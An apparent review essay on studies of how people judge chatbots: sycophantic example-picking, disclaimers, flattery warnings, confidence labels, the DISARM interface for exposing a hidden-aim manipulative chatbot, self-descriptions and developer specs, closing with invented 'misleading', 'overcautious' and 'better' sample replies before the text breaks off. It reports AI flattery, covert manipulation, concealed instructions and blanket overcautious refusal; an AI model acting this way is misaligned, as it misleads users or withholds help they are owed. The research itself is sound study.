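A chatbot can also agree by choosing facts that support the user's view. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out how this affects a perfectly logical user who thinks the chatbot draws its examples from the world at large, when it actually picks examples that fit her guess.

Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that rule A is correct and a 40% chance that rule B is. Each tells a chatbot one guess, with a 60% chance of naming A, so about 60 people name A and 40 name B. The chatbot then gives each person examples that fit their guess. After enough examples, the first 60 people are almost certain of A and the other 40 are almost certain of B, but the average belief in A is still about 60%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing about which rule is correct.

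Batista and Griffiths prove that when a chatbot draws examples from people's own guesses, seeing those examples leaves their beliefs unchanged on average. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, divides by the overall probability of seeing a given example. Here, that probability is also how often the chatbot shows the example, so the two terms cancel in the average and leave the original belief. This happens even if the user isn't thinking wishfully and is wrong only about where the examples come from.

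To test the idea, the researchers recruited 557 people for a version of a psychology task from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "goes up by two", 8-10-12 would confirm the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it.

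| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As the ordinary model chose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth version, which praised participants but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% found the rule.

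The ordinary model's results were close to those of the version instructed to confirm people's guesses. Most people in the random group also failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they had reason to keep looking. In the versions that gave sequences fitting or contradicting the guess, the chatbot's instructions required every sequence to obey the true rule, so someone who checked each sequence for accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

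The task was a five-minute number puzzle with little at stake, so the result may not carry over to political or medical beliefs, which rest on more than three rows of numbers. More participants left the random group than the confirming group before giving a final confidence rating (16.1% compared with 1.8%), which could have affected the averages. Batista and Griffiths don't report whether participants thought the chatbot was choosing its examples independently, so the experiment supports the predicted result but not the assumption behind it.

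### Users who notice, and some who don't mind

Many users know that chatbots flatter. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support, then interviewed them. Half worried about sycophancy, including that it could make them dependent or help them deceive themselves. Others called AI objective, and some said this was because it isn't human.

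One participant, April, liked that a chatbot couldn't form opinions about her, but also complained that "it wants to tell you what like you want to hear". These views are compatible, because a chatbot that is unable to judge her can still easily repeat her own views back to her. Someone can therefore notice the flattery and still believe the chatbot is impartial.

Seventeen of the 24 described learning to shape the chatbot's replies. One of them, Miran, said "the specificity of my instructions makes me trust the AI a bit more". Instructions can make a reply more relevant, but the more a user decides what the chatbot will say, the less she can learn from its agreement.

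Other people recognise the agreement and want it anyway. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants complained that chatbots were "pandering" or acted like a "yes man". Others valued the affirmation, often because nobody in their lives offered it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This group tended to say it understood them best. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so at least some users associate objectivity with being challenged.

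The strongest counter-evidence is about people's behavior. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI about the decision before making a final choice or chose right away.

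The AI was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the participant's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who had no chat. The chat also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

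Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, much as the woman would if she used a likelihood ratio of 1.14 instead of 4. Two results fit this. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. And when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than people were used to, participants' views converged less, though they still didn't diverge. But participants never estimated how slanted the advice was, and a simpler explanation is that more than a third of the arguments went against the participant's leaning, which could change her mind even if she discounted nothing.

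That would also help reconcile the result with the earlier experiments, in which the AI gave users little that could correct their views. The sycophantic AI in Cheng and colleagues' live chats raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the confirming chatbot in the number task had instructions to give only examples that fitted the user's guess.

To discount flattery, users have to know roughly how much to expect. Cheng and colleagues mention a GPT-4o update that drew a public backlash for being too sycophantic, so people can notice a large change. But a regular user could miss a smaller one and keep discounting the chatbot's agreement by the same amount, even though it now agrees with her more often.

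## Do disclaimers and warnings correct these beliefs?

A warning can lower people's opinion of a chatbot while they keep following its advice. It can also make them more careful without changing how accurate they think the chatbot is. A change in belief is therefore poor evidence that people reject more wrong answers, and even weaker evidence that they still accept the right ones.

Companies and researchers have tried four kinds of tool, all of them separate from what a model states about itself. The woman who asked about a painkiller might meet them in these forms:

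- a general disclaimer, the same under every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes"
- a warning about a specific tendency, such as agreeing with users who are wrong
- an accuracy indicator on one answer, such as "low confidence" under the reply about her painkiller
- a task in which she looks for the chatbot's faults herself

A general disclaimer appears on right and wrong answers alike, so users can't use it to decide which ones to reject. It helps only if it makes them check the answers or think harder. A confidence indicator can help more directly if "low confidence" appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

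### General disclaimers

The German researchers tested a disclaimer in October 2023, before they compared a chatbot with a scientist as a source on sunscreen. They showed 508 German adults a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality.

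In a study published in 2026, a disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot ChatAI or how credible they found its information. It lowered ratings of objectivity by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the researchers had decided beforehand to disregard effects smaller than about three-tenths. People's trust in ChatAI was far more closely related to their general attitude to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

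Many people may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on whether they remembered it. Excluding them did not change the result, but it left only about 230 people, too few to rule out a small effect on those who had paid attention. The full experiment had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers cared about, so the disclaimer probably did not reduce trust by much, though it could well have reduced it slightly.

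Everything ChatAI told participants about sunscreen was true, so anyone who trusted it less because of the disclaimer would have been doubting a right answer. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject any answers, so the experiment didn't measure acceptance of right or wrong ones.

A disclaimer that chatbots make mistakes may have little effect because people already know they do. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly and found that 81% had noticed a chatbot giving them inaccurate information in the past 30 days. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment rated their trust in chatbots at an average of only 3.43 out of 7 before they saw any warning.

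Such a disclaimer also doesn't address several folk theories. Someone who thinks a chatbot has no reason to lie can still accept that it makes mistakes, just as an honest pharmacist does. The sunscreen disclaimer did challenge the idea that a chatbot draws on a reliable store of facts, but it didn't mention motives.

Studies of behaviour give mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much they followed its advice. In another experiment it reviews, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general, but they were still influenced just as much by specific falsehoods written by AI.

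*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found a more useful effect and measured it separately for right and wrong advice. About 400 US adults answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated quantities such as a number of chickpeas. They then saw advice from ChatGPT, which the researchers had arranged to be good half the time, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red and pink.

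These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's own answer:

| What people saw | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with the disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |

With the disclaimer, people accepted less of the wrong advice without accepting less of the right advice, which is what a warning should achieve. However, the result comes from about 200 answers per group, and the overall improvement was only just significant. This pattern didn't recur on the estimates, where people with the disclaimer were less likely to adopt bad advice in full (21%, compared with 32% without it), but also less likely to adopt good advice in full (39%, compared with 47%), although the drop for good advice could be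 chance.

Participants had also worked out their own answer first, and they saw the disclaimer on only a few questions, whereas a chatbot's regular users see one every day. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* raises the possibility of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a constant warning.

The disclaimer made people rate the advice as less helpful, but not significantly less accurate. They became more selective about relying on it even though they still thought it was about as accurate, so a survey of their beliefs about accuracy would have missed this benefit.

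### Warnings about flattery

The reverse seems to happen with sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues reported an experiment with 2,610 people who had been through a personal conflict like one of four the researchers described to them. Each person discussed their conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

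Every group except a comparison group saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version read only "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything. The other two had these effects, in standard deviations, compared with no banner:

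| Rating | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

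The warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but didn't reliably change what they thought of their own conduct. The changes in perception were no larger than those in the sunscreen experiment, where perceived trustworthiness fell by about 0.14 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by about 0.2. Ibrahim and colleagues had more people in each group, so they could detect differences that the sunscreen researchers could not tell from chance.

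The gap between perception and influence is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, which was statistically significant, while feeling in the right fell by a similar amount, 0.09, which was not. The researchers had planned to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. They could not rule this out for feeling in the right, because the data are consistent with improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20 under the two explicit warnings. However, the longer warning almost certainly had no useful effect on willingness to repair the conflict.

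Even so, any protection was small, and there are good reasons why a warning might change what people believe about a chatbot without much changing its influence on them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making people feel understood. The warnings did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users but assume that they themselves are harder to fool. Or the warning may make them think they understand the system, and so rely on it more.

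The warning also doesn't give the user the other side of the story. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister, and a chatbot tells him he was right to leave her party early. Even if he completely discounts its approval, he is left with his own view of the quarrel, which probably favoured him already, and he still hasn't heard his sister's.

The experiment can't show whether people rejected more wrong answers, because the researchers didn't establish who was right in each conflict. Everyone also talked to the same approving chatbot, so the researchers couldn't measure how much influence there was for a warning to remove.

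A warning can be more useful if it tells people where a system fails. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which reading short summaries of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three subject areas. Such summaries help users decide which answers to check and which to accept, whereas a warning that a chatbot always flatters applies equally to every reply. But the review found little evidence of this kind, and no study that compared risky subject areas with safer ones.

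### Accuracy indicators

An indicator on each answer should make sorting even easier. In an experiment published in October 2026, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high.

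Some screenshots had no indicator. Others showed sources, a confidence rating or both. The confidence ratings were high or low, and appeared as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how much sources agreed. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

People rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong answers 3.62. Their average ratings were also 3.77 for answers marked as high confidence and 3.62 for answers marked as low confidence. The confidence label therefore affected their judgement about as much as whether the answer was right, and a high-confidence label raised their ratings of both right and wrong answers. A wrong answer marked as high confidence would have seemed about as accurate as a right answer marked as low confidence.

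The researchers had deliberately put high and low ratings on both right and wrong answers, so the ratings contained no information about accuracy. Ratings that were always correct would have widened the gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to 0.3. That is a small improvement on a five-point scale, and no real indicator is always correct.

Warren and colleagues measured what participants thought of the answers, not whether they accepted them. Once participants learned whether an answer was right, the indicators no longer affected their trust. Chatbot users seldom learn this, so the indicators' effect on first impressions may be the one that matters.

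Interviews with eight AI users show that a confidence indicator can even discourage checking. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

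The best evidence here on acceptance of advice comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which tested coloured highlighting of words to which the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, highlighting cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 38%. Acceptance of right advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, although that drop could be due to chance. On the estimation questions, the share of people who adopted good advice in full fell significantly, from 47% to 30%. Highlighting seems to have made people warier of good advice as well as bad. That isn't surprising, because a model can give a high probability to a word that makes its answer wrong, and the highlighting would miss that word.

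### Exposing manipulation as it happens

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot that had a hidden and harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, an interface that labelled particular replies and interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative.

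From then on, DISARM tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them and the hidden aim it might serve.

People rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot that tried to raise their rating. Ratings rose by 15.3 points in the ordinary window and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a difference of half a standard deviation. People who used DISARM also thought the chatbot was less ethical and its advice more biased.

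This effect is far larger than that of the sycophancy warnings, and larger than one might expect from the e-book experiment, where "Sponsored" labels barely changed people's choices. DISARM may have worked better because it pointed out the persuasive words. But Smith and colleagues tested all its parts together, so the opening notice alone could have produced much of the effect.

The chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, so ignoring everything it said would have counted as perfect resistance. The experiment therefore shows less acceptance of bad advice, measured as a change in belief, but it didn't test whether people would also have rejected good advice. There are signs that distrust might spread to other AI assistants. After the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone, belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind had fallen further among people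 who had used DISARM than among those who hadn't. That corrects a doubtful belief about motives, but it could also make people distrust a chatbot with no hidden aim.

DISARM also had information that no ordinary product would have. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface used that plan to label the reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other. A language model was given the same task, and its answers matched theirs barely more than chance would predict.

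Many people carried on as normal despite the labels. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and they challenged the chatbot's claims roughly six times as often as its motives.

### Asking people to find the faults

People might learn more about a chatbot's limits by testing it than by reading a warning. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to look for and flag problematic, questionable or unfair replies. Participants held 551 conversations, mostly on subjects close to their everyday use, and often did not find the problems they had expected.

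Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything. The study measured perceived trustworthiness, so it can't show whether people went on to accept more wrong answers, more right ones or both.

Some increase in trust may be reasonable, since a person who expects blatant prejudice and finds one clumsy sentence has learned that the chatbot is better than she feared. But a short search can justify only a small increase. Suppose a chatbot gives an unfair reply in one conversation out of 20. Participants held about two conversations each, and someone who has two will see nothing unfair about 90% of the time. If she first thought the chatbot was equally likely to have this fault or none, two fair conversations should raise her confidence that it has none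 from 50% to only about 53%. She would need 59 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unfair reply.

People looking for bias in a chatbot may not recognise it. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, people looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, and could overlook subtler social biases. Some biases can't be seen in a single conversation because they consist of treating two users differently. Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose partly because people took the replies to be deliberate and reasoned, and judged the chatbot by its performance and usefulness. Searching for faults exposed them to more of these replies.

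People rely less on an AI system when they have seen it make more mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI tool would manage to produce various diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it to earn a reward. Those who had seen it make one error bid an average of 27 cents, compared with 24 cents for those who had seen three and 21 cents for those who had seen five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Because participants bid on the tool as a whole, we can't tell from their bids whether they would have rejected its bad diagrams and kept the good ones.

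## How should a model describe itself?

A chatbot's replies often contain statements about the chatbot, for instance that it has no opinions, that it isn't sure, or that it has just searched the web. These statements can change from one answer to the next, unlike a banner above the chat, so they could help users decide which answers to check. A good self-description makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones.

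To test a self-description, researchers could show two groups the same mix of right and wrong answers and include the description for only one group. If that group accepts fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones, the description works. If it accepts fewer of both, the description has only made people warier. Most research on how chatbots present themselves measures trust or overall agreement instead, and neither alone shows whether people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

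### Machine, tool or companion?

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short description of language models changes how people see and use them. In November 2024 they assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

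People who had seen the companion video credited language models with more of a mind, giving an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But their trust in what the models write averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who had seen the tool video. The remaining groups fell in between.

The second experiment, in August 2025, measured reliance. After the videos, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI that other researchers had used to test explanations and sources. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half of its explanations contradicted themselves, split evenly between right and wrong answers. For example, one reply began with the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

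The videos made no significant difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which ranged from 74.4% to 76.6% across the four groups. They did affect how people responded to contradictions:

| | Agreed when the explanation was consistent | Agreed when it contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Participants who saw the machine video | 87.3% | 57.1% |

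Chen and colleagues think this suggests that seeing a chatbot as a machine may help people stay vigilant. The result is promising, but half of the self-contradictory answers in this experiment were right, so being more suspicious of them couldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The main analysis also didn't separately test whether the videos changed agreement with right answers and with wrong answers. In ordinary use, self-contradictory answers are probably wrong more often than consistent ones, so the extra suspicion would be useful.

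The machine video also explained how text generation works, and that explanation may have mattered more than the word "machine". A chatbot that only calls itself a machine doesn't explain this, and the banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on people discussing their quarrels. Chen and colleagues' descriptions also did not come from the chatbot itself. Their effect seems to weaken with practice. People who had seen the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, at 5.83 if they had not yet worked with Theta and 5.41 if they had.

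### Warmth and the personal touch

A chatbot also presents itself through its manner. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for an invented city that was planning automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected the recommendation and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then put questions to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they decided on the recommendation again.

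Every assistant used the same arguments. Some were warm, using emojis and phrases such as "Great question". Some explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Others did both or neither.

Between 54% and 60% of the people who initially approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed that rate. On the confidence scale, the plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal references reduced the shift away from the experts by about seven points, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

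So a developer can't assume that a plain, impersonal chatbot will have less influence. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the plain assistant as cold but competent, which would suit a question about flood risk, but they didn't test this. The emojis and analogies also changed the length and readability of the answers. Once the researchers controlled for these changes, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant.

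The experiment can't show whether people relied on the assistant appropriately, because it was designed so that neither side was right. No group decided twice without a chatbot, so some of the people who changed their minds might have done so anyway. Participants also rated even the "neutral" assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment didn't test a truly cold one.

Warmth may harm a model's answers more than it harms the reader's judgement. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim's group in which training models to show even superficial signs of warmth made them less accurate and more sycophantic. This is a reason to limit warmth whether or not users find it persuasive.

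### "I'm not sure, but..."

An admission of doubt is the wording best supported by evidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Perhaps readers took the impersonal version as a comment on the state of medicine and so saw no reason to doubt the system in particular.

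Without such wording, people tend to trust fluent answers too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers, measured by the probabilities they computed, with people's confidence after reading those answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match each model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved.

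Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps. The calibration gap concerns how well confidence matches accuracy. If someone is 70% confident in each of a set of answers, about 70% of them should be right. The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and adds "I'm 90% sure" to every reply is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to doubt.

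Hedging every answer has the same problem. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong:

| Which answers the model hedges | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers left unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 20 at random | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 20, chosen with some skill | 7 | 13 | 3 |

If the model hedges everything, a user with time to check 20 answers has to pick them at random and will find two errors on average. If it hedges with some skill, she can check the 20 hedged answers and find seven. A skilful hedge is a reason to check an answer rather than discard it, because discarding all 20 would also lose the 13 that are right.

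How well hedges identify likely errors depends on the model. In the 2026 experiments, Warren and colleagues' confidence labels swayed readers even though they carried no information about accuracy, while some of the markings in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* helped people choose what to check. A developer therefore needs to measure how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong before relying on hedges to guide users.

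The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one, a model can't do well by hedging everything.

### Why "I am unbiased" is weak evidence

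Suppose the woman with high blood pressure asks the chatbot whether it is unbiased, and it says yes. A biased chatbot could give the same answer as an unbiased one, either because the model can't detect its own slant or because a company that wants to hide the slant put the answer in the system prompt. Since the answer is about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1), it should barely change her belief about whether the chatbot is biased.

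Saying "I would never lie" is no better, because a liar has more reason than an honest person to say it. The experiment that introduced a mental health chatbot as caring, neutral or manipulative showed that such statements can still influence people, but any trust they create would stay the same if the chatbot got worse.

Modest statements, such as "I may have biases", are also uninformative if a model attaches them to every political answer. A self-description is informative only if it would change if the facts were different.

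An admission that goes against the company's interests is more informative. If a pharmacy's chatbot discloses an instruction to recommend the pharmacy's own brand, the disclosure is probably true, since a company has little reason to invent such an instruction and some reason to conceal a real one. Silence is much less informative, because a chatbot can also have orders to hide its purpose, as one of Salvi and colleagues' bookselling chatbots did.

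Statements that a user can check are also worth more, because a false one can come to light. Three kinds would bear on most answers:

- **What the chatbot searched.** "I searched for this and used these two pages" is easy to test by opening the pages. The software that runs the search could display the actual queries as well, so that the user needn't depend on the model's account of them.
- **Which claim is least certain.** The user can't inspect the model's confidence, but she can look up the one claim it singles out, which takes less time than checking the whole reply.
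- **Whose instructions or interests apply.** A user usually can't see the system prompt. She can check a disclosure only if the company publishes its instructions, or if the slant shows up in something visible, such as prices.

These statements protect people only if someone checks, and most people in the earlier experiment with Theta never opened a source. Even so, the students Pal and colleagues interviewed wanted this sort of help. They said citations would overcome their reluctance to trust AI over human experts.

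### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to its Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, when the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current edition, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as meaning that a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that met this standard would tell users what it had searched and where it was guessing.

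OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, written for an earlier edition, stated the aim that models be objective by default and not steer users with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) made a similar commitment for ChatGPT, along with one to put users' benefit ahead of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. The most basic commitments and the order in which instructions take priority had not changed.

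OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or other developers can override. If objectivity is a default, a claim to be objective might be fair for ChatGPT but false for a campaign group's chatbot running on the same model. An honest answer about bias therefore depends on the product as well as the model.

The October edition also contains less about personality. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Mowshowitz regrets the loss of passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which he considers more than style. The Harborview experiment gives little reason to think that removing them will make people rely on the model less.

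*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January, focuses on character and describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. It rules out even white lies. Claude may decline to share information about itself, including its instructions, but it should not lie about itself or pursue a hidden agenda. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the constitution's reason, which is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them "both about themselves and about the world". Anthropic says that more specific guidelines should never conflict with the constitution, so a rule for one product shouldn't permit Claude to lie.

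On contested political questions, Askell and colleagues want Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. If a user asks for its view, Claude can decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. This is more candid than saying "I have no opinions", and it contradicts the folk theory that chatbots have none. Their constitution for Claude still appears to be current, since Anthropic named it as the aim of training for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mowshowitz contrasted it with OpenAI's Spec in November 2026.

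Neither document is evidence of how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI describes its Spec as a target, not as a claim about what its models already do. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that nobody knows how consistently models follow their developers' published specifications. OpenAI has since built its own tests to measure how well models follow the Spec, including its defaults on honesty (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). These tests can show whether a model follows the rules, but not whether people who read its replies reject more wrong answers.

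### What the US government asks of the models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles, which apply only to language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

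In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles to their contracts. An executive order of this kind binds agencies until a president revokes it or a court blocks it.

The order requires models to express uncertainty only where the evidence is weak, which is close to what the experiments support. Its idea of neutrality is harder to apply, because a model can pass one test of neutrality and fail another, and a supplier could truthfully report only the pass. Critics can also object that the order is not itself neutral, since it singles out one side's ideas as dogma.

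The most useful provision concerns disclosure. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. People outside the company can read and test these, unlike a chatbot's assurance that it is neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their documents, but ordinary users seldom see the instructions that a shop or employer has added.

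### Three questions and nine sample replies

The following replies are invented examples. No experiment has tested any of them as a whole, though there is evidence for some of their parts.

Suppose a user has been reading a chatbot's answer about rent control and asks, "Are you unbiased?"

| Version | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Misleading | "Yes. I'm an AI, so I have no opinions and nothing to gain." |
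| Overcautious | "No. All AI is biased, so please don't rely on anything I write." |
| Better | "Probably not completely. In a 2025 study, Americans thought nearly every model they rated leaned left on political questions. My answer on rent control gave two arguments for it and one against. I can write the strongest case for each side, with a source for each, so you can compare them." |

The misleading self-description presents the model's lack of opinions as evidence that it has no bias, but a model without opinions can still be biased. A user who followed the overcautious description would doubt the date of an election as much as a judgment about rent control, so she would reject right answers along with wrong ones.

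The better version bases its statement about political slant on Westwood and colleagues' ratings. It also reports something about this answer that the user can check by counting. Its offer to argue both sides fits the finding that people of all parties preferred unslanted answers, and models can give more balanced replies when asked. But nobody has tested whether telling users which way models tend to lean helps them spot a slanted answer. It might just lead conservatives to reject more correct answers and liberals to accept more incorrect ones.

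Now suppose the woman with high blood pressure is using a pharmacy's chatbot, which has instructions to recommend the pharmacy's own brand. She asks, "Would you lie to me?"

| Version | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Misleading | "Never. I have no reason to lie." |
| Overcautious | "I can't rule it out. Anything I tell you could be deceptive, including this." |
| Better | "My developer trained me not to, but a dishonest system would tell you the same, so don't take my word for it. I can also be wrong without lying. This pharmacy has asked me to recommend its own brand first. Here is a table of three painkillers with the same active ingredient and their prices." |

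The better reply discloses an interest that affects the recommendation instead of trying to prove honesty. Disclosure alone may do little, as the labels on sponsored books showed, so the reply adds a table like the ones that reduced sponsored flight recommendations. In those tests the customer asked for the table, and no one has tested whether it works as well when a chatbot volunteers it. The pharmacy would also have to permit the disclosure.

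Suppose she then asks about the advice itself: "Where did you get this?" The chatbot had searched the web before it answered.

| Version | Sample reply |
|---|---|
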